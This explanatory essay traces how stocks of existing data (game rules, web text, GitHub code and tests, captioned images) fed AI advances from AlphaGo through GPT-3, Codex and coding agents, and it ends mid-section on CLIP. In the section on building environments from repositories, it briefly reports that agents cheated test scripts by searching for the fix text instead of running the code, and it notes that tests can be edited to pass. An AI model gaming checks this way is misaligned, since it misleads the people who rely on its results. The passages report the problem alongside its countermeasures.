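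*On AI and Compute*, a forum post about an analysis by OpenAI, reports that AlphaZero, a closely related program that also learned chess, used tens of thousands of times as much compute as AlexNet. Later open programs such as KataGo learned through self-play with much less compute, but only after DeepMind had published the method.

In Go, data and compute were partly interchangeable. A program can generate its own examples because the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. AlexNet could not have generated its own labelled photographs, since no simple rule determines whether a picture shows a whippet. The game records reduced the computing power needed, so they mattered most to groups that could not afford thousands of chips.

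## Web text and the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3

A program that learns language has to start from text people have written because, unlike AlphaGo Zero, it cannot generate its own training examples from a set of rules. The web already held trillions of words in 2019, and earlier programs had learned from many of them without attracting much attention. OpenAI then trained two neural networks on web text, announcing GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and add numbers after seeing a few examples, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of these tasks.

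### Web text before GPT-2

Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded by Gil Elbaz in 2007, copies web pages and gives the copies away. Its archive begins in 2008, and it adds a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages. People wrote those pages mostly to sell things, report news or talk to one another, so the text accumulated for reasons unconnected with AI.

Researchers were using web text long before GPT-2. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google trained language models for machine translation on about two trillion words, nearly ten times as much text as GPT-3 would later process in training. The models relied on counts of word sequences. To estimate how likely "mat" is after "cat sat on the", a computer counts how often all five words occur in that order and divides by the count for the first four.

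Most word sequences never occur in the text being counted. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10^23 five-word sequences, and two trillion words contain at most two trillion of them. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are perfectly good English, and for those the program must use counts of shorter phrases. Counting also treats every word as unrelated to every other, so the program learns nothing about dogs on rugs from a thousand sentences about cats on mats. More text therefore mainly adds rarer phrases to the tables. When researchers trained word-count models on Common Crawl in 2014, translations improved by 0.5 to 1.4 BLEU points. This was a useful gain, but the models only helped a translation program choose between candidate sentences.

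### How a transformer predicts the next word

The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, avoids both problems. It works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a token in GPT-3's text averages about 0.7 of a word. The network predicts the next token as follows:

1. The computer replaces each token with a list of numbers, 1,600 long in GPT-2 and 12,288 long in GPT-3. Training gives similar lists to words that people use in similar ways, so sentences about cats also improve predictions about dogs.
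2. At each position, attention gives every earlier token a weight and mixes in information from the tokens with the highest weights. Bahdanau's translation network used attention to look back at the source sentence, whereas a transformer applies it to the text it is continuing.
3. A small network processes the result at each position separately.
4. The computer repeats steps 2 and 3 in every layer. GPT-2 has 48 layers and GPT-3 has 96.
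5. The final list of numbers becomes a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

To write text, the program chooses a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. GPT-2 can use the previous 1,024 tokens and GPT-3 the previous 2,048, compared with four words in the counting example. Transformers are well suited to GPUs because they can process all the positions in a passage at once during training, while an LSTM has to process them in order.

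Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate the number of parameters in a transformer as roughly 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. For GPT-3, this comes to 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 174 billion.

Training needs no labels, because the next token in the text is the right answer. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct token. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 50 per cent and 2.30 when p is 10 per cent. The average penalty is called the loss.

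*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), the GPT-2 paper, explains why this training might teach more than grammar. Web pages contain accidental demonstrations of many tasks. For example, one sentence in GPT-2's training text contains a French remark followed by its English meaning in brackets. A network will predict the bracketed words better if it can translate, so training favours parameters that let it do so.

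### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues measured how fast prediction improves with size. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When text was plentiful and training ran long enough, the loss L followed a smooth curve:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. At GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, meaning a typical probability of 10 per cent for the correct token. At GPT-3's size, the loss is 1.61 and the typical probability is 20 per cent. OpenAI stopped training GPT-3 well before its loss reached that limit, so the actual loss was somewhat higher.

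Similar curves describe the effect of more text, with an exponent of 0.095, and more compute, with an exponent of 0.050. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, exponents this small mean that even a very large increase in compute may reduce the loss only modestly. Researchers fitted the curves to the range they have tested, and the curves may not hold beyond it. Text and network size must also eventually grow together, because a small network cannot represent everything in a large body of text, and a large network gains little from its extra parameters if it has too little text.

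Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter.

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind corrected this balance. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes their approach. They modelled the loss as a sum of terms, including one that shrinks as parameters increase and another that shrinks as tokens increase. They then looked for the lowest loss at a fixed amount of compute, using the approximation

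compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepMind researchers concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat an earlier DeepMind model that was four times its size and had used about the same compute. By this rule, OpenAI underestimated the value of web text in 2020 and should have used GPT-3's compute to train a network of about 51 billion parameters on about one trillion tokens.

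### How OpenAI selected the text

Radford and colleagues considered Common Crawl for GPT-2 but found, as an earlier group had, that much of it was unintelligible. They instead collected the pages behind every outgoing link that had earned at least three points on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on posts. They took the score as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting, useful or funny. After cleaning, the collection, called WebText, held about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. Reddit's users had sorted these pages for free and for their own purposes, unlike the people who checked ImageNet's pictures.

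Reddit could not supply enough text for GPT-3, so OpenAI went back to Common Crawl. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team trained a simple program to tell curated text, such as WebText, from ordinary web pages. The program gave every page a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI then selected pages partly at random so that some unusual ones would get through. A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42 per cent chance of being kept, and one with a score of 0.5 had less than a 3 per cent chance. The team also removed near-duplicates. The filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text, from crawls between 2016 and 2019, to 570 gigabytes.

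| Source | Tokens available | Share of GPT-3's training | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Links from Reddit | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| First book collection | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Second book collection | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

OpenAI left more than half of its filtered web pages unused while repeating the sources it considered best. It had enough text overall, but good text was scarce enough to be worth repeating.

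The web pages meet the conditions for an overhang better than ImageNet's labels or parallel texts do. They were older than the method, free to download and written for other reasons. Word-count models had already learned from even larger collections, but they extracted so little that most of the pages' value was still unused. Counting that value as an unused stock stretches the idea of an overhang, but less than it did with parallel texts, because neural translation did an existing job better, while transformers used web text for tasks that no word-count model could perform.

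### What changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters. Training it took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Radford and colleagues don't report the training compute for GPT-2, but OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's size, on the same 300 billion tokens. The full model took 132 times as much compute as this smaller version.

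The table below compares the two models with the best earlier results that Brown and colleagues list, mostly from systems trained for the specific task. Both models received examples in the prompt (the text a user gives the model to continue) for translation and factual questions, but not for the other tests.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA), accuracy | 63.2% | 76.2% | 68.0% |
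| Questions about a passage (CoQA), F1 score | 55 | 81.5 | 90.7 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions), accuracy | 4.1% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French, BLEU | 5 | 32.6 | 45.6 |

Some of the gain in translation came from the choice of training text rather than from scale. Radford and colleagues had removed most non-English text from WebText, leaving only 10 megabytes of French, while 7 per cent of the words in GPT-3's training text were not English. Brown and colleagues doubted that 35.0 was the best French-to-English result. From English to French, GPT-3 still scored below the 39.0 that Google's translation network reached in 2016.

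Scores on LAMBADA give a rough estimate of how sudden the advance was. The record rose 4.8 points in a year, from GPT-2's 63.2 per cent in February 2019 to 68.0 per cent when Microsoft released a model with 17 billion parameters. At that rate, GPT-3's score without examples in the prompt was about a year and a half ahead of trend. With examples, it scored 86.4 per cent, about three and a half years ahead. The earlier rate is based on only two results, as it was for AlexNet, so these estimates could easily be wrong by a year or more.

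The larger figure depended on the prompt as well as on scale. When given examples in its prompt, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 also beat Microsoft's much larger model, although OpenAI had trained it with 1.5 per cent of the full model's compute. With a better prompt, a model less than twice GPT-2's size could therefore get much of the way to the LAMBADA record.

### Smooth gains and new abilities

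Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to see which abilities improved steadily with size. The loss stayed close to the earlier curve as compute increased another hundredfold. Translation scores and accuracy on factual questions also rose smoothly, as did the models' ability to pass for human writers. People correctly identified 76 per cent of the smallest model's short news articles as machine-written, compared with 55 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model and 52 per cent for the largest, which is barely better than guessing.

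On arithmetic problems, the 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and fewer than 10 per cent of harder problems. But the largest model got every two-digit addition right, along with 80 per cent of three-digit additions and 94 per cent of three-digit subtractions. A search of the training text found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

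Part of this leap comes from the scoring, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each digit right 45 per cent of the time, it will get about 9 per cent of three-digit answers right. At 93 per cent per digit, it will get about 80 per cent of them right. The largest model is also thirteen times the size of the next largest, and nobody knows what a model of 50 billion parameters would have scored. The results are consistent with either a sudden change or a fairly quick, continuous one.

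In-context learning was the ability that most impressed people at the time. A user writes solved examples in the prompt, usually between ten and a hundred, and adds a new problem, which the model completes without any change to its parameters. In one test, GPT-3 had to recover words with a random punctuation mark or space between each letter and the next. It recovered 8 per cent without examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with a hundred. People rarely write this way, so the model had probably not practised the task in training. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns such tasks from the prompt or recognises something similar from its training.

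According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), this behaviour was mostly absent in GPT-2. However, Radford and colleagues had already put example translations in GPT-2's prompts, with poor results. Across 42 benchmarks, the benefit of examples grew gradually with model size. On LAMBADA, examples cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. A useless technique can therefore become useful at a particular model size even though its benefit grows steadily.

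GPT-3 also had clear weaknesses. It did no better than chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. A programming error had left some test questions in its training text, and retraining would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues estimated the effect by scoring the unaffected questions separately. On LAMBADA the score fell only from 86.4 to 86.0, but they marked a few other results as doubtful.

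### Who expected it

OpenAI predicted in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that performance would keep rising with more compute and data. Early in 2020, however, some researchers pointed to slow progress on LAMBADA and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was the wrong path. Even Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who strongly favours scaling, admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) to having suspected that the gains were starting to tail off. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a discussion found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more text.

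In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones estimated that GPT-3 had cost $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital projects, so any of them could afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects of that size at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months.

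Jones saw two possible obstacles to further scaling. Kaplan and colleagues expected their curves to break down at less than three times GPT-3's compute. GPT-3's chips were also worth about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several projects 100 times larger could exhaust the supply of chips. Jones was less worried about running out of text, because a model 1,000 times larger would need 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books alone contained more words than that.

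The hundredfold leap did not come within months. In April 2022 the largest comparable model was Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used roughly 65 times as much as GPT-3. Jones was right that much larger models were possible and that the supposed limit on the curves would not stop them, but wrong about the timing by years.

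Replying to Jones, Gwern suggested why richer companies had not acted sooner. Google's main AI group wanted practical results, and DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, guided by the human brain. OpenAI could not outspend DeepMind on DeepMind's own approach, so it bet on making simple networks larger. If this is right, the companies with the resources did not use them because they did not believe in the method. Christiano's argument from competition depends on rivals being able to recognise a valuable opportunity, and here most of them apparently did not.

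*The Scaling Hypothesis* estimated that models with trillions of parameters would need thousands of GPUs and cost between $10 million and $100 million, but Gwern doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race. In a later comment, Gwern argued that GPT-3 had used up only the hardware that a modest industrial research budget could buy, and that far more was available to anyone willing to spend a tenth of what a drug company loses on one failed medicine.

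This reading fits the next two years better than Jones's. By the time of *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, but nobody had produced a model 100 times larger. However, Gwern wrongly predicted in that essay that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT appeared that November, rival companies rushed to respond, and Gwern added a note calling this the essay's most important wrong prediction.

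The hardware is a weaker example of an overhang than the text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. Nvidia had designed the V100 for data centres and AI rather than games. Even $5 million was far more than most research groups could spend on a project.

### How much public text is left

The web is still growing. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages and 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content, and the whole archive exceeds 10 pebibytes. These totals overstate the amount of useful text because they include page code and because successive crawls revisit many of the same pages. If the rest of the archive resembles the pages OpenAI filtered in 2020, only a small fraction of it is worth training on.

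In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public text written by people, adjusted for quality and repeated use, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. GPT-3's training used about a thousandth of the central estimate. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which is 12 per cent of the central estimate and between 4 and 36 per cent across the plausible range. Some of Alibaba's text came from other AI models, so the share of human-written text it used was smaller. The leading American companies generally do not publish comparable figures.

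The amount of text in a large training run therefore grew about 120-fold in five years, much faster than the stock of human-written text. Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. Text from AI models can extend the supply, most reliably in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

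## Public code and models that write programs

Before anyone trained a large language model, programmers had put a great deal of source code on the web, mainly so that other people could use it and help improve it. OpenAI's Codex, announced in 2021, learned to write programs by imitating this public code. A few years later, AI developers also began turning the bug reports and tests stored with the code into problems that a computer can grade automatically, and training models to solve them.

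### What GitHub holds

GitHub, a website that opened in 2008, stores software projects and lets strangers work on them together. Each project has a repository, which contains its files and a record of every change. Anyone can read a public repository, and open-source projects also let people reuse the code.

Much of this material explains or checks the programs. Programmers write comments in ordinary language to explain what their code does. Users report bugs in posts called issues, and somebody with a fix can submit a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers can accept or reject. Many projects also include unit tests, short programs that run one piece of code and check the result. A test for a leap-year function might check that it returns "no" for 1900 and "yes" for 2000. Projects often run all their tests automatically after each change to see whether it broke anything.

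Researchers were studying this archive long before Codex. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, trained word-count models, like those Google had trained on web text, on ten Java projects and a large collection of C programs. They measured a model's uncertainty about the next token in bits, where b bits is equivalent to choosing among 2^b equally likely options. The uncertainty was about 8 bits for English, or roughly 250 options, but only 3 to 4 bits for Java, or 8 to 16 options. Java's strict grammar was only part of the reason. The models had also learned each project's habits, since they predicted the project they were trained on better than other Java projects.

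Hindle and colleagues then added their model to Eclipse, a program for writing Java that already suggested the next word using the rules of the language. In a simulation on 200 files, the combination saved 61 per cent more keystrokes than Eclipse alone when offering two suggestions at a time, and 27 per cent more when offering ten. The model helped mostly with short words. A year later Allamanis and Sutton (2013), in *Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling*, used 352 million lines of Java, 100 times as much code, and got significantly better suggestions, though their model still only suggested code for a programmer to accept.

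In their 2012 paper, Hindle and colleagues also proposed translating between English and code, which is much closer to what Codex does. Programmers usually describe each change in a short message, so a project's history pairs English with code, much as Hansard pairs English with French. Hindle and colleagues suggested using these pairs, along with code comments. They identified the right data nine years before Codex but lacked a method that could learn enough from it.

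### Codex and HumanEval

GPT-3 could write simple Python functions, although OpenAI had not trained it for that. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built on this ability. In May 2020 the team collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. After removing files that looked machine-generated or contained little readable text, they had 159 gigabytes, about four times as much as GPT-2's WebText. They then further trained models from the GPT-3 family, with up to 12 billion parameters, to predict the next token on 100 billion tokens of this code.

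The team tested the result on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems they wrote because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the code. A solution counts as correct if it passes all the unit tests, which average 7.7 per problem. Codex solved one problem, which asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions in a list, in 17 per cent of its attempts.

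The score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Making only k attempts would leave the result largely to luck, so the team made n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this formula over all the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and two pass. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and 56 of them include no correct attempt. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent, while pass@1 is 20 per cent.

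| Model | Parameters | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 12 billion | 0% | not given |
| Tabnine, a commercial autocomplete tool | not given | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, smallest | 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Codex, medium | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, largest | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

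The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures for two of these results, 11.4 per cent for GPT-J with one attempt and 70.2 per cent for Codex with a hundred. The hundred-attempt score is useful only to someone who has tests to pick out a correct program. Without tests, choosing the attempt the model gave the highest average probability worked better than choosing at random.

### Code or general text

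Training on code appears to have mattered most for the results in the table. The smallest Codex model solved some problems, while the 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which was a thousand times larger, solved none. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two openly available models whose training data was 8 per cent GitHub code, also beat the GPT-3 family. Size mattered too, since Codex's scores rose smoothly as its parameters increased.

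Chen and colleagues tested the value of general text more directly by comparing models that started from GPT-3's parameters with models trained only on code. They expected the first group to do better because HumanEval's descriptions are in English. Those models learned faster, but their final results were no better, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. General web text therefore saved computing time without raising the limit on quality, which depended on the public code. However, the code-only models were also trained on plenty of English in code comments.

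A later result suggests that general text helps more. According to *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), the developers of Code Llama found that, for a given budget, starting from the general model Llama 2 worked better than training on code alone. The two findings are compatible because a faster start matters more when training has to stop early.

Public code fits the definition of an overhang about as well as web text does. It had accumulated over twelve years for other reasons, and earlier models had extracted little from it. The further training also took little compute by OpenAI's standards. Six times 12 billion parameters times 100 billion tokens is 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 2 per cent of GPT-3's training compute, not counting the model's earlier training on text. But nobody can say how many years ahead of trend Codex was, because HumanEval was new and had no earlier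 scores. GPT-Neo and GPT-J appeared in the same year with intermediate results, so the advance was less abrupt than a comparison with GPT-3 suggests.

When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, and this gap was wider in larger models. A model trained to predict the next token continues bad code with more bad code, because that is what usually follows it on GitHub. Each extra step in a task description also cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three.

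### Turning tests into training

Tests can distinguish code that works from code that only looks typical. Chen and colleagues had already made some use of this in 2021, when they ran the automatic tests in public projects, recorded each function's inputs and outputs, and turned about 40,000 functions into practice problems. Training on these and another 10,000 problems from programming contests raised the largest model's single-attempt score from 28.8 to 37.7 per cent. The model still learned by imitating correct solutions, and the tests only helped to select the problems.

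Later developers trained models on the test results themselves. They package a bug from a project's history as a training environment, which works as follows:

1. The computer restores the project to its state before the fix, inside a container, which is an isolated copy of all the software the project needs to run.
2. The model reads the issue, then searches the files, runs commands and edits the code, often over many turns. A model working in this way is a coding agent.
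3. The computer runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the original fix and should now pass. The second group passed before and should still pass.
4. The model receives a reward of 1 if every test in both groups passes, and 0 otherwise.
5. Training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which DeepMind also used when copies of AlphaGo's network played one another.

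*Li²SAO* (2026) uses this reward and restores the original test files before scoring, so an agent can't succeed by changing the tests. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the all-or-nothing reward standard, but point out that it gives a nearly correct fix the same zero as a useless one.

The tests play the same role as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero, but they are a less reliable measure of success because a faulty program can pass a weak set of tests.

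### Building environments from repositories

Early collections of environments took hundreds of hours of human work and covered only a few projects, because old software is tedious to install and each project installs differently. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reduced this work in *SWE-smith* by having an agent install each project once and then planting new bugs in it. Some bugs came from a language model rewriting a function, some from automatic edits such as deleting a condition, and some from undoing real pull requests. The team kept only the bugs that made at least one test fail. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories, cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

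*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) began with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and narrowed them to about a million that included tests. An agent then built a container for each one and wrote a script that had to fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one. Some agents cheated by writing scripts that searched the files for the text of the fix without running the program, so another model checked for this. The result was 807,693 environments from 52,960 repositories. Some of the environments had vague descriptions or tests that did not match the task.

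In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used agents to write tests and problem descriptions where the originals were missing or inadequate. They produced 100,000 tasks from 6 million pull requests.

All three teams measured their gains on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) used the same benchmark to test reinforcement learning on environments that another group had built.

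| Study | Tasks available | What the model learned from | Issues solved before | Issues solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 50,137 | 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| *SWE-Universe* | 807,693 | 500,000 successful attempts by a larger Qwen model | 50.3% | over 61% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100,000 | 71,498 successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22% | 64% |
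| *Explore More, Drift Less* | part of a set of about 21,000 | rewards for its own attempts | 31.3% | 47.9% |

The largest gains in the table come from copying stronger models. In the first three studies, the tests only selected which of the stronger model's attempts to copy, so the results partly reflect that model's ability. *Explore More, Drift Less* is better evidence for the value of the tests, because its model learned only from its own successes and failures. Its training data also excluded every repository in the benchmark. *SWE-Universe* reports a separate experiment without a stronger model to copy, in which reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's score on issues in several programming languages from about 32 to 42 per cent.

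Yang and colleagues also compared kinds of bugs by training a small model on 507 successful attempts to fix each kind. It solved 9.2 per cent of issues after training on reversed pull requests, compared with 8.8 per cent for rewritten functions and 8.6 per cent for automatic edits. These differences are within the margin of error. A project with good tests can therefore supply many useful problems even if its history contains few suitable bugs.

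Programmers had written the tests and issues years earlier to maintain software. As late as February 2026, Zhao and colleagues described repositories, issue trackers and project histories as "largely untapped" for building large training sets. This material looks like an overhang, although it was not ready to use. Developers needed agents that could install the projects cheaply, and models that could already solve some of the issues, since a model that always fails gets no reward to learn from. Earlier training on public code had helped produce both the agents and the models.

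### The change in late 2025

By 2025 the leading American companies were training models on checkable problems at a large scale. The programmer Willison (2026) says in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of the year improving their models' code with this kind of training. In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and in Willison's view coding agents went from often working to mostly working.

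Other programmers described a sharper break. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the output of agents "slop" and preferred autocomplete. By February 2026, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

Benchmarks show a smaller change. Willison recorded SWE-bench Verified scores of 77.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, and 77.9 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November. That comparison leaves out Opus 4.5, which came out within the following week and was the model that most impressed many programmers.

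METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to a model's results to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimates this length at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as quoted in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. For an 80 per cent success rate, the length was 27 minutes, slightly below the 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

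METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised its earlier estimates using a new set of tasks. It raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11 per cent and the estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by 55 per cent. This reduced the ratio between the two by 28 per cent, so some of the apparent jump came from the choice of tasks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures, including METR's. Progress had sped up on three, but the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, not a change in late 2025. These three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Progress in late 2025 was therefore fast, but probably no faster than over the previous year.

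The change may have been a threshold effect. In January, Willison (2026) suggested that the models had improved incrementally and crossed "an invisible capability line". Small gains in accuracy per step compound over a long task, as they did over the digits in GPT-3's sums. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes 36 per cent of 20-step jobs, and at 98 per cent per step it finishes 67 per cent. METR's results only partly fit this explanation, because Opus 4.5 did better on long tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones.

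The Christmas break probably contributed as well. Fowler (2026) points out in *November Inflection* that it gave busy people time to try the new models.

### Users who had not caught up

*Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a forum post from December 2025, argued that programmers had fallen behind what the models could already do. It quoted Karpathy's feeling that it was possible to be "10X more powerful" by combining tools released over the past year. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said he began tracking down a memory leak by hand while a colleague asked Claude, which fixed it. He also reported completing 259 pull requests in thirty days, with Claude writing every line.

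These accounts make some lag believable, but the tenfold figure is a guess about one person's work, and Cherny has an interest in promoting the product. Many of the pull requests may also have been small. A reader of the post described Opus 4.5 failing to follow a simple plan in a medium-sized project until someone told it to reread the plan. Another reader thought programmers could get much more from the models by asking them to review their own work, and that companies' procedures were a bigger obstacle.

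Even if the lag was large, it is better described as slow diffusion, the spread of an existing capability to more users. It was not an overhang in the sense used here, because no new method was turning an older stock of hardware or data into greater capability. The unused resource was the ability of finished models, some only weeks old, which people needed to learn how to use.

Existing tests may be part of the accumulated work behind sudden advances in AI programming. In March 2026 Willison described how Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, used an agent to speed up Liquid, a program Lütke had created in 2005. The agent ran about 120 experiments and made Liquid 53 per cent faster on its benchmarks. The project already had 974 unit tests, so the agent could check whether each change had broken anything.

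## Captioned images and text-to-image generation

Programs that draw pictures from written descriptions improved greatly in 2021 and 2022. They learned from images that people had posted on the web with text attached, much as Codex learned from code that came with comments. In 2021 OpenAI used these pairs of images and text for three methods, so we can use this case to test whether one stock of data can supply several advances in quick succession.

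### Alt text and other captions

HTML, the language of web pages, lets authors attach a description called alt text to an image. Browsers display it when the image fails to load, screen readers speak it for blind users, and search engines use it to index the page. Only a very small fraction of images on the web have alt text, as Sharma and Soricut (2018) pointed out in *Conceptual Captions*, but that is still tens of billions of images.

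Many of these descriptions are poor. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists problems including stock phrases, spam, duplicates and text that does not match the image. Those on photo-sharing sites are not much better. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considered a public collection of 100 million photographs in which many titles were automatic filenames such as 20160716_113957.JPG. Only 15 million had a usable title or description in English.

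Captions that people write for researchers are more accurate but much scarcer. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes from 2014, has about 330,000 images with such captions.

To build Conceptual Captions, a team at Google started with over 5 billion images from about a billion English web pages. The team's software checked that each image's alt text overlapped with the labels an image-recognition program gave it. The software also replaced names with general words, so a caption naming a film star became "actor on the red carpet". The process rejected 99.94 per cent of the images and left 3.3 million image-caption pairs, of which human raters judged about 90 per cent accurate.

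OpenAI collected far more captioned images. For its image-recognition model CLIP, it searched for image-text pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 terms, mostly common words from Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each term. For its image generator DALL-E, it gathered 250 million pairs, including Conceptual Captions. It published neither collection, so a volunteer project called LAION built open ones.

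| Collection | Date | Pairs | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 2014 | 330,000 | yes |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | yes |
| CLIP's training data | 2021 | 400 million | no |
| DALL-E's training data | 2021 | 250 million | no |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 413 million | yes |
| LAION-5B | March 2022 | 5.85 billion | yes |

LAION-5B, released less than four years after Conceptual Captions, is about 1,800 times as large. LAION started with roughly ten times as many candidates and kept 12 per cent of them, while Conceptual Captions kept 0.06 per cent. Most of the growth therefore came from accepting worse captions, which made sense only once training methods could learn from them.

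### How CLIP matches images with text

CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together. For example, a batch might contain three such pairs: a dog with "Rex at the beach", a car with "used hatchback for sale" and a bowl of soup with "easy tomato recipe".

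1. The networks produce six lists, one for each image and caption, and the computer scales each list to the same length.
2. The computer compares every image with every caption. It multiplies their lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives 1 for identical lists and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| | "Rex at the beach" | "used hatchback for sale" | "easy tomato recipe" |
|---|---|---|---|
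| Dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Car | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
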